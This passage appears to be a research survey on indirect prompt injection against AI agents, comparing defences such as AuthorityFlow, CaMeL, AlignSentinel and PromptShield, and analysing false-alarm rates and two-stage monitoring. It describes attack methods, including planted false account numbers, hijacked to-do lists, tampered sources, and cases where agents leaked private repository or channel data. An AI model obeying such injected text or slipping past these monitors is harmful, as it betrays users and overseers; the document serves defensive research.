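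The page that lists the attacker's address as the colleague's supports the claim that the address is the colleague's, but it has no authority to determine the colleague's address, so the value fails the authorisation test. The user's contacts have that authority but contain a different address, so the value would fail the support test if the agent cited them as its evidence. A source check that never compared the value with the source's contents could accept that citation.

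### FactAuthBench

To measure the problem, Wang and colleagues built FactAuthBench, a set of 144 pairs of cases drawn from AgentDojo's four applications. Both cases in a pair have the same user task, but only one contains the attacker's text. An attack succeeds if the attacker's value appears in a call that the agent executes.

The table compares AuthorityFlow with seven other defences, four of which haven't come up before. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, IPIGuard plans in advance which tool calls depend on which others, and DRIFT plans both the calls and the constraints on their arguments. The last row shows AuthorityFlow with a repair step added. All figures are percentages.

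| Defence | Attack success, Qwen3.6-27B | Attack success, GPT-4o | Benign utility, Qwen3.6-27B | Benign utility, GPT-4o | Utility under attack, Qwen3.6-27B | Utility under attack, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.06 | 57.64 | 90.28 | 81.94 | 3.47 | 27.78 |
| Sandwiching | 72.22 | 52.08 | 91.67 | 83.33 | 20.83 | 34.72 |
| Spotlighting | 69.44 | 59.72 | 92.36 | 84.72 | 25.69 | 30.56 |
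| IPIGuard | 47.92 | 67.36 | 70.83 | 81.94 | 16.67 | 20.14 |
| MELON | 79.17 | 43.06 | 86.81 | 79.17 | 2.78 | 25.00 |
| AttriGuard | 73.61 | 46.53 | 86.11 | 76.39 | 14.58 | 34.03 |
| DRIFT | 39.58 | 37.50 | 86.11 | 79.86 | 44.44 | 36.81 |
| CaMeL | 0.69 | 2.08 | 43.75 | 39.58 | 29.17 | 26.39 |
| AuthorityFlow | 9.03 | 5.56 | 82.64 | 73.61 | 27.08 | 20.83 |
| AuthorityFlow with repair | 9.03 | 5.56 | 84.72 | 75.00 | 58.33 | 60.42 |

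Without a defence, Qwen used the attacker's value in 134 of the 144 cases. Instruction-based attacks on AgentDojo usually succeed much less often. This attack probably works more often because a false account number or address looks like the information the agent was told to find and contains no instruction for a careful model to refuse.

MELON and AttriGuard do badly because both look for the effect of injected instructions, not for false facts. Planning the tools in advance doesn't reliably help either. With IPIGuard, which does this, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often than with no defence.

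With CaMeL, only one attack on Qwen succeeded, but the agent completed just 63 of the 144 harmless tasks. With AuthorityFlow, it completed 119, but 13 attacks succeeded. An operator might reasonably prefer CaMeL for bank transfers, though few users would accept a calendar assistant that fails at more than half of its harmless tasks.

AuthorityFlow has low utility under attack because blocking a call leaves the user's task unfinished. The repair step proposes a replacement value, which must pass the same two tests. This step roughly doubled the share of attacked tasks that Qwen completed, without letting additional attacks through.

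Removing parts of AuthorityFlow shows what each one contributes. These tests all used Qwen as the agent.

| Version | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.64 | 9.03 |
| Without the authorisation test | 86.81 | 62.50 |
| Without the support test | 84.03 | 28.47 |
| Without task-specific permissions | 59.72 | 7.64 |
| Without tracing of intermediate facts | 56.94 | 11.81 |

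The authorisation test matters most for security, but the support test also clearly helps. Task-specific permissions do almost nothing to stop attacks, but they avoid false alarms, whereas fixed ratings for sources lower utility by 23 percentage points. This is good evidence for deriving permissions from the request rather than relying on fixed contracts alone.

A language model makes all of these judgements, and the choice of model makes a large difference. With Qwen3.6-27B as the verifier, 9.03% of attacks succeeded, compared with 15.28% for GPT-4o and 24.31% for Llama-3.3-70B. Benign utility also fell, to 75.69% with GPT-4o and 62.50% with Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that a verifier may work less well when it differs from the agent's model. Their main results give little support for this, because the Qwen verifier cut successful attacks by about 90% whether the agent was Qwen or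 GPT-4o. The verifier's ability seems a more likely explanation.

The same team built AuthorityFlow and FactAuthBench, which is a reason for caution. In every benchmark case, the attacker controls only text that has no authority over the value, and the protected records stay correct. AuthorityFlow was designed to recognise this situation, whereas the other defences ran with their standard settings. No other team has yet designed its own attacks to test AuthorityFlow and published the results.

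*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) gives separate evidence of the problem, using a benchmark built at Amazon. It has 90 cases in which the user's request names the source that should settle a decision. In one, a buyer's evidence in a dispute cites a false refund policy, and the agent may pay too much while still doing the task it was given. With a defence that restricts which tools the agent may use, 15.4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 17.0% without it.

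A detector that finds and removes injected text did better. It cut the success rate of attacks on the task's objective to 2.4%, but 9.5% of attacks on what the agent observes and 12.1% of attacks on its record of the situation still succeeded. The success rate without a defense is far below FactAuthBench's 93.06%, so it depends heavily on how researchers construct the cases and which agent they test.

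### Attacks that argument checks don't cover

A source that is allowed to fill a field can fill it with anything. If the page contains false claims or a link to a fraudulent site, the agent can copy them into the body of the email, and PACT will let it through because a body may contain external text. Fan and colleagues exclude such attacks from PACT's guarantee. On Agent-SafetyBench, a broad collection of unsafe agent behaviour, PACT blocked 90.1% of cases involving loss of property but only 48.1% of those involving misinformation.

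They also do not cover attacks that lead the agent to choose a dangerous tool and fill its arguments with trusted values. An injected instruction might persuade the agent to delete a file that the user had named for another purpose. The file name would pass a provenance check because it came from the user. Systems that derive a list of permitted actions from the request, such as ToolFence and PACE, can catch some of these cases because the user never asked for a deletion.

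A call to the right tool with the right value can still be wrong if the agent makes it twice. ToolFence assembled a set of 285 unauthorised calls, many of which came at the wrong stage of a task or repeated an earlier action. Checking the tool caught 31 of them, and checking the source of the arguments caught another 23. Checking the stage caught 113, as did checking the number of uses. The proportions reflect how the set was built, but a monitor that checked only tools and sources would have let most of these calls through.

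The five remaining calls came from a single banking task in which the user's own request listed the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The source check passed because the number came from the user. A provenance rule can't distinguish a value the user chose freely from one that somebody tricked the user into supplying.

A similar problem arises when an attacker alters the source the user relies on. If someone tampers with the flight search itself, the false flight code comes from the expected source, so AuthGraph accepts it. AuthGraph also accepts names an attacker has added to a file if the user told the agent to invite whoever the file lists. Wang and colleagues argue that in such cases the agent stays within the authority the user gave it. They left two successful attacks of this kind out of AuthGraph's reported attack success rate on AgentDyn.

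## When following outside instructions is what the user wanted

A user who tells an agent to invite everyone named in a file has put the file's author in charge of the guest list. Requests like this are common, and they make it impossible to label some instructions from their text alone. Suppose a shared file contains the sentence "Install the backup tool, then email the team that it's ready." A user might ask an agent to do any of these things:

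- summarise this file
- follow the setup steps in this file
- complete the to-do list in this file

If the user wants a summary of the file, the agent should report the sentence telling it to install the tool, but install nothing. The sentence counts as an injection because the user didn't request the installation, and acting on it would override the user's request. If the user wants the setup done, the agent is expected to install the tool. A user who asks the agent to complete a to-do list gives even broader permission, approving every item in advance even if the items are unrelated. A detector that reads only the file will therefore be wrong for at least one of these users.

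Even for the summary, blocking the sentence isn't quite right. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring an embedded instruction, processing it as data and executing it. Its test inserts a short question into a document and checks which of these the model does. If the task is to count the names in the document, the question adds one name, so a model that processes it as data should count one more. If the task is to translate the document, the model should translate the question too. By the same standard, a defence that deletes the sentence about the backup tool prevents the installation but leaves the summary incomplete.

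### Competing definitions of an injection

Zou and colleagues designed PIShield to treat any instruction in outside text as an injection, which makes examples easier to label because the labeler doesn't need to know the user's request. But PIShield would flag the backup sentence for all three users. Its 0.5% false-positive rate isn't evidence against this, because the clean test texts came mostly from question-answering datasets, which contain few setup guides or to-do lists.

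A definition can instead compare the instruction with the user's request. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AlignSentinel*, rank the developer's system instructions above the user's request, and the user's request above tool results. An instruction is misaligned if it tries to override a task set at a higher level, and aligned if it is consistent with that task. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) similarly bases the label on what the user authorised and which actions the system provides. It also warns that an attack can stay on the user's topic, for instance by corrupting the total of an invoice the user wants summarised. A detector therefore can't treat an instruction as aligned just because it is on topic.

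He and colleagues, who developed AttriGuard, consider a tool call suspicious if it depends on outside text more than the user's task warrants. They exclude attacks on the agent's written answer and cases of "pure explicit delegation", in which the user authorises outside text to fully determine the same action or argument that the attacker wants, as with an editable to-do list. The two exclusions removed four of AgentDojo's 96 user tasks from their tests.

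The definition still covers cases where the user lets outside content determine only part of what the agent does. In one example, the user asks the agent to read a web page, then email Alice if it is in English and Bob otherwise. The page may determine whether Alice or Bob gets the email, but an email to Carol would still count as an attack. The definition seems to exclude an attacker who only wants Bob to get the email, because the user has let the page determine which of the two receives it.

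The table applies the three definitions to the backup sentence.

| Definition | Summary | Setup steps | To-do list | Attacks it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any instruction in outside text (PIShield) | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | False facts with no instruction |
| An instruction that conflicts with the user's task (AlignSentinel) | Flagged if it competes with the summary | Accepted | Accepted | False facts, and harmful items on a list the user approved |
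| An action that outside text causes beyond what the user authorised (AttriGuard) | Flagged if the agent tries to install the tool | Accepted | Out of scope | Changes to the written answer, and harmful items on a list the user approved |

The entry for AlignSentinel and the summary is conditional because the definition has a gap. The author of a setup guide writes instructions for human readers and isn't trying to override anyone's summary. Such a sentence is plainly an instruction, but it neither supports the user's task nor conflicts with it. (Probes trained in the standard way also flag most harmless instructions of this kind.)

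Some detectors combine definitions of injection. *AgentWatcher* (2026) prompts its judge to treat additional tasks in the agent's response as a sign of injection, which tests for override. The prompt also tells the judge to report any injected prompt it finds when the response is correct, which tests for presence.

The same alarm can raise a defence's score, leave it unchanged or lower it, depending on how the test is designed. When MELON stopped agents that were paying a bill or working through a to-do list, Zhu and colleagues argued that the alarms were justified. Another group, He and colleagues, removed such tasks from their evaluation. A benchmark that measures whether agents can follow helpful instructions would count the same alarms as failures.

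### AlignSentinel's three labels

AlignSentinel is a detector that labels each tool output as containing no instruction, an aligned instruction or a misaligned instruction. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about current promotions at an online shop. A tool result that lists the discounts contains no instruction. If it also includes a suggestion to check the product pages for discount codes, the instruction is aligned. If it instead includes a request for the agent to find out what other shoppers nearby have put on their wishlists, the instruction is misaligned.

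The detector uses the model's attention weights. Jia and colleagues observed that tokens in a misaligned tool result attended less to the user's request than tokens in other results did. For each token i of the tool result and token j of the request, AlignSentinel collects the weight from i to j in every head of every layer. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives a list zᵢⱼ of 1,024 numbers for each pair.

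The simpler version averages these lists over all pairs,

z̄ = (1 / (|x| |s|)) Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼ,

where |x| and |s| are the numbers of tokens in the tool result and the request. A small neural network then converts z̄ into three probabilities. The other version passes each zᵢⱼ through part of the network before averaging, which can preserve details that an early average would lose. For example, two pairs with the values (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same average as two pairs that are both (0.5, 0.5).

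Unlike Attention Tracker, which relies on a few selected heads, AlignSentinel learns from all of them and from examples of aligned instructions.

No existing benchmark had enough aligned instructions, so Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to write a new benchmark. It covers eight domains, such as coding and shopping, with ten agents in each. For indirect injection, each agent has about 200 tool results with misaligned instructions, 100 with aligned instructions and 100 with no instructions. They trained on eight agents per domain and tested on the other two.

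With Qwen3-8B, the version that processes pairs before averaging wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless tool results and missed about 2% of misaligned ones. These rates are averages over the eight domains, and another table in the paper gives lower ones for the same model. In most of its remaining errors, this version confused aligned instructions with no instruction, which matters little for security. On the same tests, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless results but missed 70% to 100% of misaligned ones, depending on the domain. DataSentinel wrongly flagged up to 48% of harmless results.

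The detector also worked on data from other sources. On the tool-use part of IHEval, a benchmark about conflicting instructions, this version made no errors with any of three models. On a collection of standard injection attacks, it wrongly flagged 0% to 6% of harmless inputs and missed at most 5% of attacks.

These error rates are excellent, but the benchmark may not test what makes the problem hard. Jia and colleagues also trained an ordinary text classifier on the same examples and, according to their description, gave it only the tool result, without the user's request. It wrongly flagged at most 3% of harmless results in any domain and detected every misaligned instruction in five of the eight domains. Much of the benchmark can therefore be solved without knowing what the user wanted.

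This is probably because each test case keeps the user's request fixed and changes the tool result. Testing the backup sentence would require keeping the text fixed and changing the request. The aligned examples are also mild. A suggestion to check a product page is advice the agent can pass on to the user, while a setup step requires the agent to act. AlignSentinel's results are good evidence that a detector can learn to accept helpful advice, but much weaker evidence that it can decide whether a user authorised an action.

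### Tasks that depend on what the agent finds

Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers on prompt injection and concluded that most defences treat the user's request as a complete specification of the task. Only seven of the 41 defences they examined could support, without human help, tasks whose next step depends on what the agent finds. They built a benchmark, AGENTPI, around five such tasks, each with a matching attack, and tested eight defences using GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The last column of the table gives the results for MELON and for Progent, which limits the tools the agent may use.

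| The user's request | The attacker's goal | Attack success with MELON or Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Use a named tool next | Make the agent use a different tool | Near zero |
| Take a value from a tool result | Replace the value | Little better than no defence |
| Do one thing if a condition holds, otherwise another | Make the agent take the wrong branch | Little better than no defence |
| Find the lowest price, or make a similar calculation | Make the agent reach the wrong answer | Little better than no defence |
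| Follow the instructions in a particular document | Make the agent exceed what the user meant to allow | Near zero |

The defences stopped attacks that needed an unexpected tool, but failed when the tool was expected and the attacker had influenced the reason for using it. When a request depends on a condition such as the weather, outside text is supposed to affect the choice of action, so a test for outside influence can't distinguish a true weather report from a false one.

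A defence can achieve the seemingly encouraging result for delegated instructions by refusing to follow any instructions in the document. Progent probably did something similar, because its benign utility fell below 30%. It also finished faster than the undefended agent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to early refusals. They had classified both MELON and Progent among the seven defences able to support such tasks, so a design that allows delegation doesn't guarantee that the agent can still do its work.

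### Defences that block helpful instructions

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss more directly, using 60 user tasks in shopping, managing software on GitHub and daily life. To finish each task, the agent has to read at least one helpful outside instruction. This might be a bank's request to verify a payment with a one-time password from the user's inbox, or a notice on a web page to log in before downloading a bill. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gave 560 attack cases.

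AgentDyn's tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues say that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it goes. They also object to where AgentDojo places some attacks. One is in the main text of a harmless person's own website, so it is unclear whether the owner or an attacker is giving the instruction. On AgentDyn's web pages, attackers can write only in advertisements.

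The table gives the results in per cent, with GPT-4o as the agent. The Tool Filter defence selects the tools for a task before the agent reads any outside text.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 55.5 | 37.8 |
| Sandwiching | 63.3 | 56.1 | 31.2 |
| Spotlighting | 55.0 | 52.2 | 27.6 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| PIGuard | 10.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
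| ProtectAI | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every defence that kept attack success below 5% also stopped the agent from completing at least two-fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete. CaMeL, which plans every step in advance, blocked every attack, but the agent completed no tasks. Tool Filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request but were needed later. Of these defences, DRIFT, which can revise its plan, let the agent complete the most tasks.

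Unlike the other two classifiers, Prompt Guard 2 let the helpful instructions through, probably because Meta trained it to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions. But when it found an attack, it discarded the whole tool output, including information the agent needed, so utility dropped to 20.8% under attack. It also missed enough attacks that more than a quarter succeeded.

Li and colleagues conclude that PIGuard and ProtectAI can't tell helpful instructions from malicious ones, which may be true, but their experiment doesn't isolate this. Liu found that PIGuard also flags a plain confirmation that a password has changed, which contains no instruction. Such errors add up over long tasks. If errors were independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged one clean output in ten would interrupt about half of all tasks with seven outputs. Testing on a version of AgentDyn without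 the helpful instructions would show how much of the loss they cause.

The benchmark is also small, so each task is worth 1.7 percentage points, and its standard attack rarely works on newer models. Without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the harmless tasks, and only 0.9% of the attacks succeeded. Adding PIGuard cut the share of harmless tasks it completed to 13.3%, even though there were few successful attacks to prevent.

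### What more context can settle

Arguably, these detectors just need more context. A detector with access to the user's request can tell whether the user asked for a summary or for setup. Knowing where an instruction appears also helps. AgentDyn points out that an instruction in a shop's official interface deserves more trust than the same words in a customer review, and it includes real details such as GitHub's official email address so that agents can use these clues.

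A detector can also examine everything the agent has done. *DriftNet* (2026) treats a successful injection as a drift away from the user's goal over several steps. Its detector flagged none of 218 test runs in which the agent had resisted an attack, and 2.9% of deliberately difficult harmless runs. Such results suggest that context prevents many false alarms when the user has a definite goal.

When a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, even the full request can't serve as a fixed point for judging which actions the user wanted, because the user has asked for whatever the list contains. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user left the choice of action to outside content than when the user named the action. A similar limit applies to AttriGuard, as He and colleagues acknowledge. The more authority a user gives to outside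 text, the less extra influence an attacker needs, and the more an attack looks like something the user wanted. In such cases, they argue, AttriGuard still attributes the action correctly but can't verify whether the list is authentic.

For the to-do list, it then helps to know who wrote each item. An edit history could show that a stranger added the last one, and a system with permissions for each source could reject it. That works if the user meant "the items I wrote". But a user who shares a list so that other people can add to it may have meant other people's items too, and the wording of the request is the same in both cases.

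Several of the helpful instructions in AgentDyn would make a careful person hesitate. In one, a friend emails the user to ask for a replacement light bulb and includes the username and password of her shopping account to pay for it. The email is genuine in the benchmark, but someone who had broken into the friend's mailbox could send the same message. Another is a web form that offers half off the next purchase in return for the email address on the user's shopping account. A third comes from GitHub, after the agent tries to upload changes that conflict with someone else's. It instructs the agent to download the other changes first or force an overwrite. Either option would complete the upload, but overwriting could destroy a colleague's work, and a user who asked only for the upload has not said which option is acceptable.

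An unclear boundary can also help an attacker. When He and colleagues tested AttriGuard against adaptive attackers, every successful attack had the same goal, to make the agent visit a particular website. Visiting one more site is a reasonable step when a user has asked for information, so two people reading the log could disagree about whether anything went wrong.

Human labels are therefore not a fully reliable standard. *The Devil is in the Context* assigns its labels relative to a stated reviewer background, partly because an agent may understand a language or encoding that a reviewer doesn't. The data also contains label errors. Of the 12 attacks that DriftNet missed, nine had an "injected" tool result with no legible instruction.

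In unclear cases, the user can say whether they wanted an instruction followed, and agents sometimes ask. In AgentDyn, agents frequently stopped for confirmation at unexpected steps, such as requesting a one-time password by email. This left tasks unfinished and lowered utility, so Li and colleagues added a system instruction to complete every task without asking. Their results therefore don't cover an agent that checks with the user before spending money from a friend's account.

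## False alarms, rare attacks and the cost of checking

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, so even an accurate detector can raise most of its alarms on harmless text. Benchmark scores don't reflect this because attacks make up so much of the test data. Liu's main AgentDojo test had 432 injected outputs and 585 harmless ones. An email assistant might read thousands of messages before it came across one attack, and every false alarm would interrupt a user or take up someone's time.

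### How many alarms are real

Suppose a detector screens N tool outputs and a share p of them are attacks. It flags TPR × N × p attacks and FPR × N × (1 − p) harmless outputs. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is the first number divided by the sum of the two. N cancels out:

precision = TPR·p / (TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)).

In Liu's AgentDojo test, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 detected 69.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The table applies those rates to one million tool outputs.

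| Share of outputs that are attacks | Attacks | Attacks flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 6,940 | 9,900 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 694 | 9,990 | 6.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 69 | 9,999 | 0.7% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. The number of false alarms barely changes, while the number of true alarms falls a hundredfold. In the last row, an investigator would check about 145 alarms for each attack found. At five minutes per alarm, that is about 12 hours of work per attack found. Even then, 31 of the 100 attacks would still have reached the agent.

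Catching more attacks hardly helps when attacks are this rare. A detector that caught all 100 would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.7% to 1%. For half of the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the detector could flag no more than about one in 14,000 harmless outputs.

### How common attacks are

Which row of the table applies depends on the application. For their cost estimates, Kale and Vishwanath assume that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. They note that this is close to a recent estimate for résumés and higher than estimates for web pages. The difference makes sense, because job applicants have an obvious motive to influence the software that ranks them, while few website owners gain anything by addressing a stranger's agent. A detector that is useful for screening résumés could therefore raise too many false alarms per real attack in a browser.

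The best-known cases on deployed products show what an attack can do, but not how often attacks happen. Besides the Microsoft 365 Copilot email flaw, disclosed in 2025, Kale and Vishwanath cite an agent that published data from its user's private GitHub repositories after reading a message in a public issue, and Slack's AI assistant, which leaked content from private channels through a link it showed the user. Because one piece of text was enough to expose private data in each case, an operator may reasonably accept 145 alarms per attack if the data is sensitive and each check takes little effort.

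The share of attacks can also change quickly. Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on how it tested the model, that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. An operator might see no attacks for weeks and then hundreds in a day. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents this way, so past attack rates may be a poor guide to future ones.

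### False alarms over a whole task

An agent usually reads several tool outputs per task, and one false alarm can be enough to stop it. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm across n harmless outputs is 1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ, where FPR is the false-positive rate for a single output. At a 1% rate, a task with ten outputs has a 9.6% chance of a false alarm, and a coding agent that reads 100 files has a 63% chance. To keep the chance below 1% for the ten-output task, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1%.

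Liu measured the effect directly by counting the harmless AgentDojo tasks in which a detector flagged at least one output. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the outputs and would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. At the average of 3.5 outputs per task, the formula predicts that 70.5% of tasks would be stopped.

Part of the gap arises because tasks differ in length, and applying the formula to the average length overstates the result. PIGuard's errors probably also cluster, because a detector that flags one password confirmation will tend to flag the next. Its false alarms would then fall on fewer tasks than if they were random. A user could retry after a random error, but someone whose task includes changing a password would probably get the same alarm every time.

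### PromptShield's case for very low false-positive rates

In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should test detectors with this arithmetic in mind. A classifier normally flags a text when its estimated probability of an attack exceeds 50%, which treats false alarms and missed attacks as equally serious. When nearly all inputs are harmless, false alarms matter more. Operators should therefore choose a tolerable false-positive rate and set the threshold to match. The team tested detectors at false-positive rates of 1%, 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.05%.

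Their argument applies most strongly to model providers. The developer of an email assistant only has to screen the assistant's inputs, but a provider that screens all its traffic also has to check an enormous number of ordinary chatbot conversations. These almost never contain injections, since users have little reason to attack themselves. Jacob and colleagues therefore included conversations among their harmless examples. Training on these reduced false alarms on conversations, but at the strictest threshold the share of attacks caught in application data fell from 70.9% to 53.7%.

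Existing detectors did badly under these conditions. Meta had reported that the first Prompt Guard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but on PromptShield's data it caught 12.8%. PIGuard caught more attacks at that rate (20.4%), even though its AUROC of 0.765 was well below Prompt Guard's 0.874, so an operator who chose between them by AUROC would have picked the one that caught fewer attacks.

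Jacob and colleagues then trained their own detector from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The first two columns of the table give its measured rates, and the other two give values calculated from those rates with the precision formula.

| False-positive rate | Attacks caught | Alarms that are real, 1% attacks | Alarms that are real, 0.01% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 94.8% | 49% | 0.9% |
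| 0.5% | 87.8% | 64% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 65.3% | 87% | 6.1% |
| 0.05% | 47.5% | 91% | 8.7% |

The stricter settings work well when 1% of inputs are attacks. When only 0.01% are attacks, even the strictest setting misses more than half of them, and over 90% of its alarms are false.

The measured rates are also somewhat optimistic because Jacob and colleagues set the thresholds on the test data, and they write that they should have used separate validation data. The test set had about 24,000 items, so at a false alarm rate of 0.05% the threshold depended on at most a dozen harmless items. The study also left out tool calls and longer conversations, so the results may not hold for agents.

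Very low false-positive rates are hard to measure. Horizon-Labs, the best detector in Liu's comparison, flagged none of 339 clean AgentDojo outputs. If those outputs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.9%. To establish a rate below 0.01% with similar confidence, an operator would need about 30,000 harmless outputs without an alarm. Public agent benchmarks are far too small for this, but an operator's own logs might be large enough.

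### A cheap filter and a slower check

PromptShield's results also depended heavily on model size. At a 1% false-positive rate, the version with 61 million parameters caught only 7.6% of attacks, while the version with 8 billion caught 94.8%. Running a large model on every tool output is expensive, so many operators screen everything with a fast filter and use a slower model to examine only what the filter flags. A false alarm from the filter then leads to one extra check instead of a blocked task.

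If the filter catches a share t₁ of attacks and the second model confirms a share t₂ of those, the system catches a share t₁·t₂ of all attacks. Its false-positive rate is f₁·f₂, where f₁ is the filter's false-positive rate and f₂ is the share of the filter's false alarms that the second model wrongly confirms. The second model can't catch an attack that the filter missed, so operators usually want the filter to flag too much rather than too little.

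Kale and Vishwanath calculated what such a filter would cost. They compared a standard probe with one trained on matched harmless examples, and assumed the second model detects every attack passed to it. The table gives medians over six models. The strict threshold flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the applications used for training.

| Applications and threshold | Second checks per million outputs, standard | Second checks per million outputs, matched | Successful attacks caught, standard | Successful attacks caught, matched |
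|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default | 315,000 | 74,000 | 100% | 99% |
| Familiar, strict | 20,000 | 21,000 | 79% | 95% |
| New, default | 290,000 | 41,000 | 100% | 88% |
| New, strict | 60,000 | 37,000 | 80% | 82% |

If each check takes one second, the standard probe leads to about 88 hours of checking in familiar applications at the default threshold, and the matched probe leads to about 21. At the strict threshold, both lead to about six hours. The threshold therefore affects checking time more than the training data does, although the matched probe catches more attacks for the same amount of checking.

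The number of outputs sent to the second model depends on how much of the harmless text looks like an instruction. If half of the normal outputs contained instructions for human readers, the standard probe would send 611,000 outputs per million at the default threshold, and the matched probe would send 191,000. At the strict threshold, they would send 82,000 and 73,000, roughly four times as many as before. Kale and Vishwanath projected these figures from their test cases and didn't measure them in real traffic, but an agent that works through setup guides and to-do lists could plausibly come close to them.

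Anthropic has published measurements for a related two-stage system, the classifier that decides whether a proposed tool call may go ahead in the "auto mode" of its coding agent, Claude Code. According to these figures, which the blog mbgsec (2026) reproduces, the fast first stage had a false-positive rate of 8.5% on 10,000 items of real traffic, and the full system had a rate of 0.4%. The second stage therefore cleared all but about one in 21 of the false alarms.

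It also missed more bad actions. The miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user intended, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 artificial cases of data theft. The 17% is a rough figure because there were so few real cases.

This classifier judges tool calls, not incoming text, but it gives an idea of what a second stage can achieve. In the earlier example with 100 attacks per million outputs, Prompt Guard 2 raised 9,999 false alarms. If a second model confirmed the same share of them, about 470 would remain, alongside real alarms for at most 69 of the 100 attacks. Precision could then rise from 0.7% to about 13%, which is higher than PromptShield's detector achieves at its strictest setting.

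### What happens after an alarm

Dropping a flagged output is quick and needs no human review, but the agent loses whatever the output contained. If the agent carries on, it may give the user an incomplete answer with no sign that anything is missing.

Pausing the task preserves the information and leaves the decision open. A user who is watching may lose a few seconds. If the agent is working overnight, the task isn't done in the morning, and a pause in one step can hold up everything that depends on it.

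People are slow at checking alarms and often wrong. If a million outputs included 100 attacks, Prompt Guard 2 would raise about 10,070 alarms. A person would need about 840 hours to check them at five minutes each, while a second model would need under three hours at one second each.

The person may not catch the attack either. Hyrax's *Claude Code Goes Auto-Default Aug 14* (2026) describes an Anthropic study in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands the company had planted, while the auto mode classifier caught 89%. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it cited the result when it replaced approval prompts with auto mode as the default. The testers were also approving commands, a slightly different task from reviewing suspicious emails. Still, when attacks are rare, someone who has approved a hundred harmless requests in a row is unlikely to read the next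 one carefully. In Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), OWASP contributor Ariel Fogel argues that manual review can fail once an agent carries out the actions, and that monitoring has to run at the agent's speed.

Instead of dropping a flagged tool result, a system can warn the agent and let it continue. According to the blog gu-log (2026), Claude Code passes the flagged result to the agent with a warning to keep to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does much less harm than it would if the output were dropped, but an attack may still succeed if the agent ignores the warning. Repeated warnings can also lower benign utility, as Dong and colleagues' reminder did when it appeared at every step.

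### What developers run

Anthropic says in a 2026 engineering post that a probe on its servers scans file contents, web pages, command output and responses from external tools before they enter Claude Code's context. According to the September system card, the company runs such probes across many of its products. In auto mode, the tool-call classifier runs as well, so an attack has to get past checks on both the incoming text and the resulting action.

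Meta's *LlamaFirewall*, an open-source system released in 2025, also uses layers of checks. Kale and Vishwanath cite it as an example of pairing a fast detector such as Prompt Guard with slower checks by a language model. Meta's figures for Prompt Guard 2 come from tests on jailbreaks, so Liu's 69.4% is a better guide to its performance on tool outputs.

Liu's comparison gives no rates for Microsoft's detection service, Prompt Shields. The available evidence on Google concerns probes for risks other than prompt injection. Kale and Vishwanath cite work on production probes for Google's Gemini models, and report that placing probes in front of larger classifiers can cut costs by more than a factor of ten.

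Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded on 3.1% of single attempts and in 20.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The tests used the public version of the service, which may include additional safeguards, so these rates measure the whole system and the contribution of any detector is unknown.

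The same system card reports how much Anthropic's safeguards reduce successful attacks. The attackers refined their text over 200 attempts per scenario in the coding and computer-use tests (in computer use, the model operates a graphical interface) and ten in the browser test. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before acting.

| Setting and safeguard | Opus 5, without → with | Opus 4.8, without → with | Mythos 5, without → with |
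|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, probes | 0.56 → 0.18 | 7.03 → 2.09 | 0.45 → 0.41 |
| Computer use, probes | 0.54 → 0.25 | 7.14 → 5.11 | 0.82 → 0.46 |
| Browser, auto mode | 3.70 → 0 | 31.5 → 0.08 | 29.7 → 0 |

With Opus 4.8, the older model, the probes cut successful attempts by about 70% in coding but only 28% in computer use. Auto mode nearly eliminated them in the browser, but Anthropic doesn't give browser results for the probes alone, so it's unclear how much of that improvement came from the check on tool calls.

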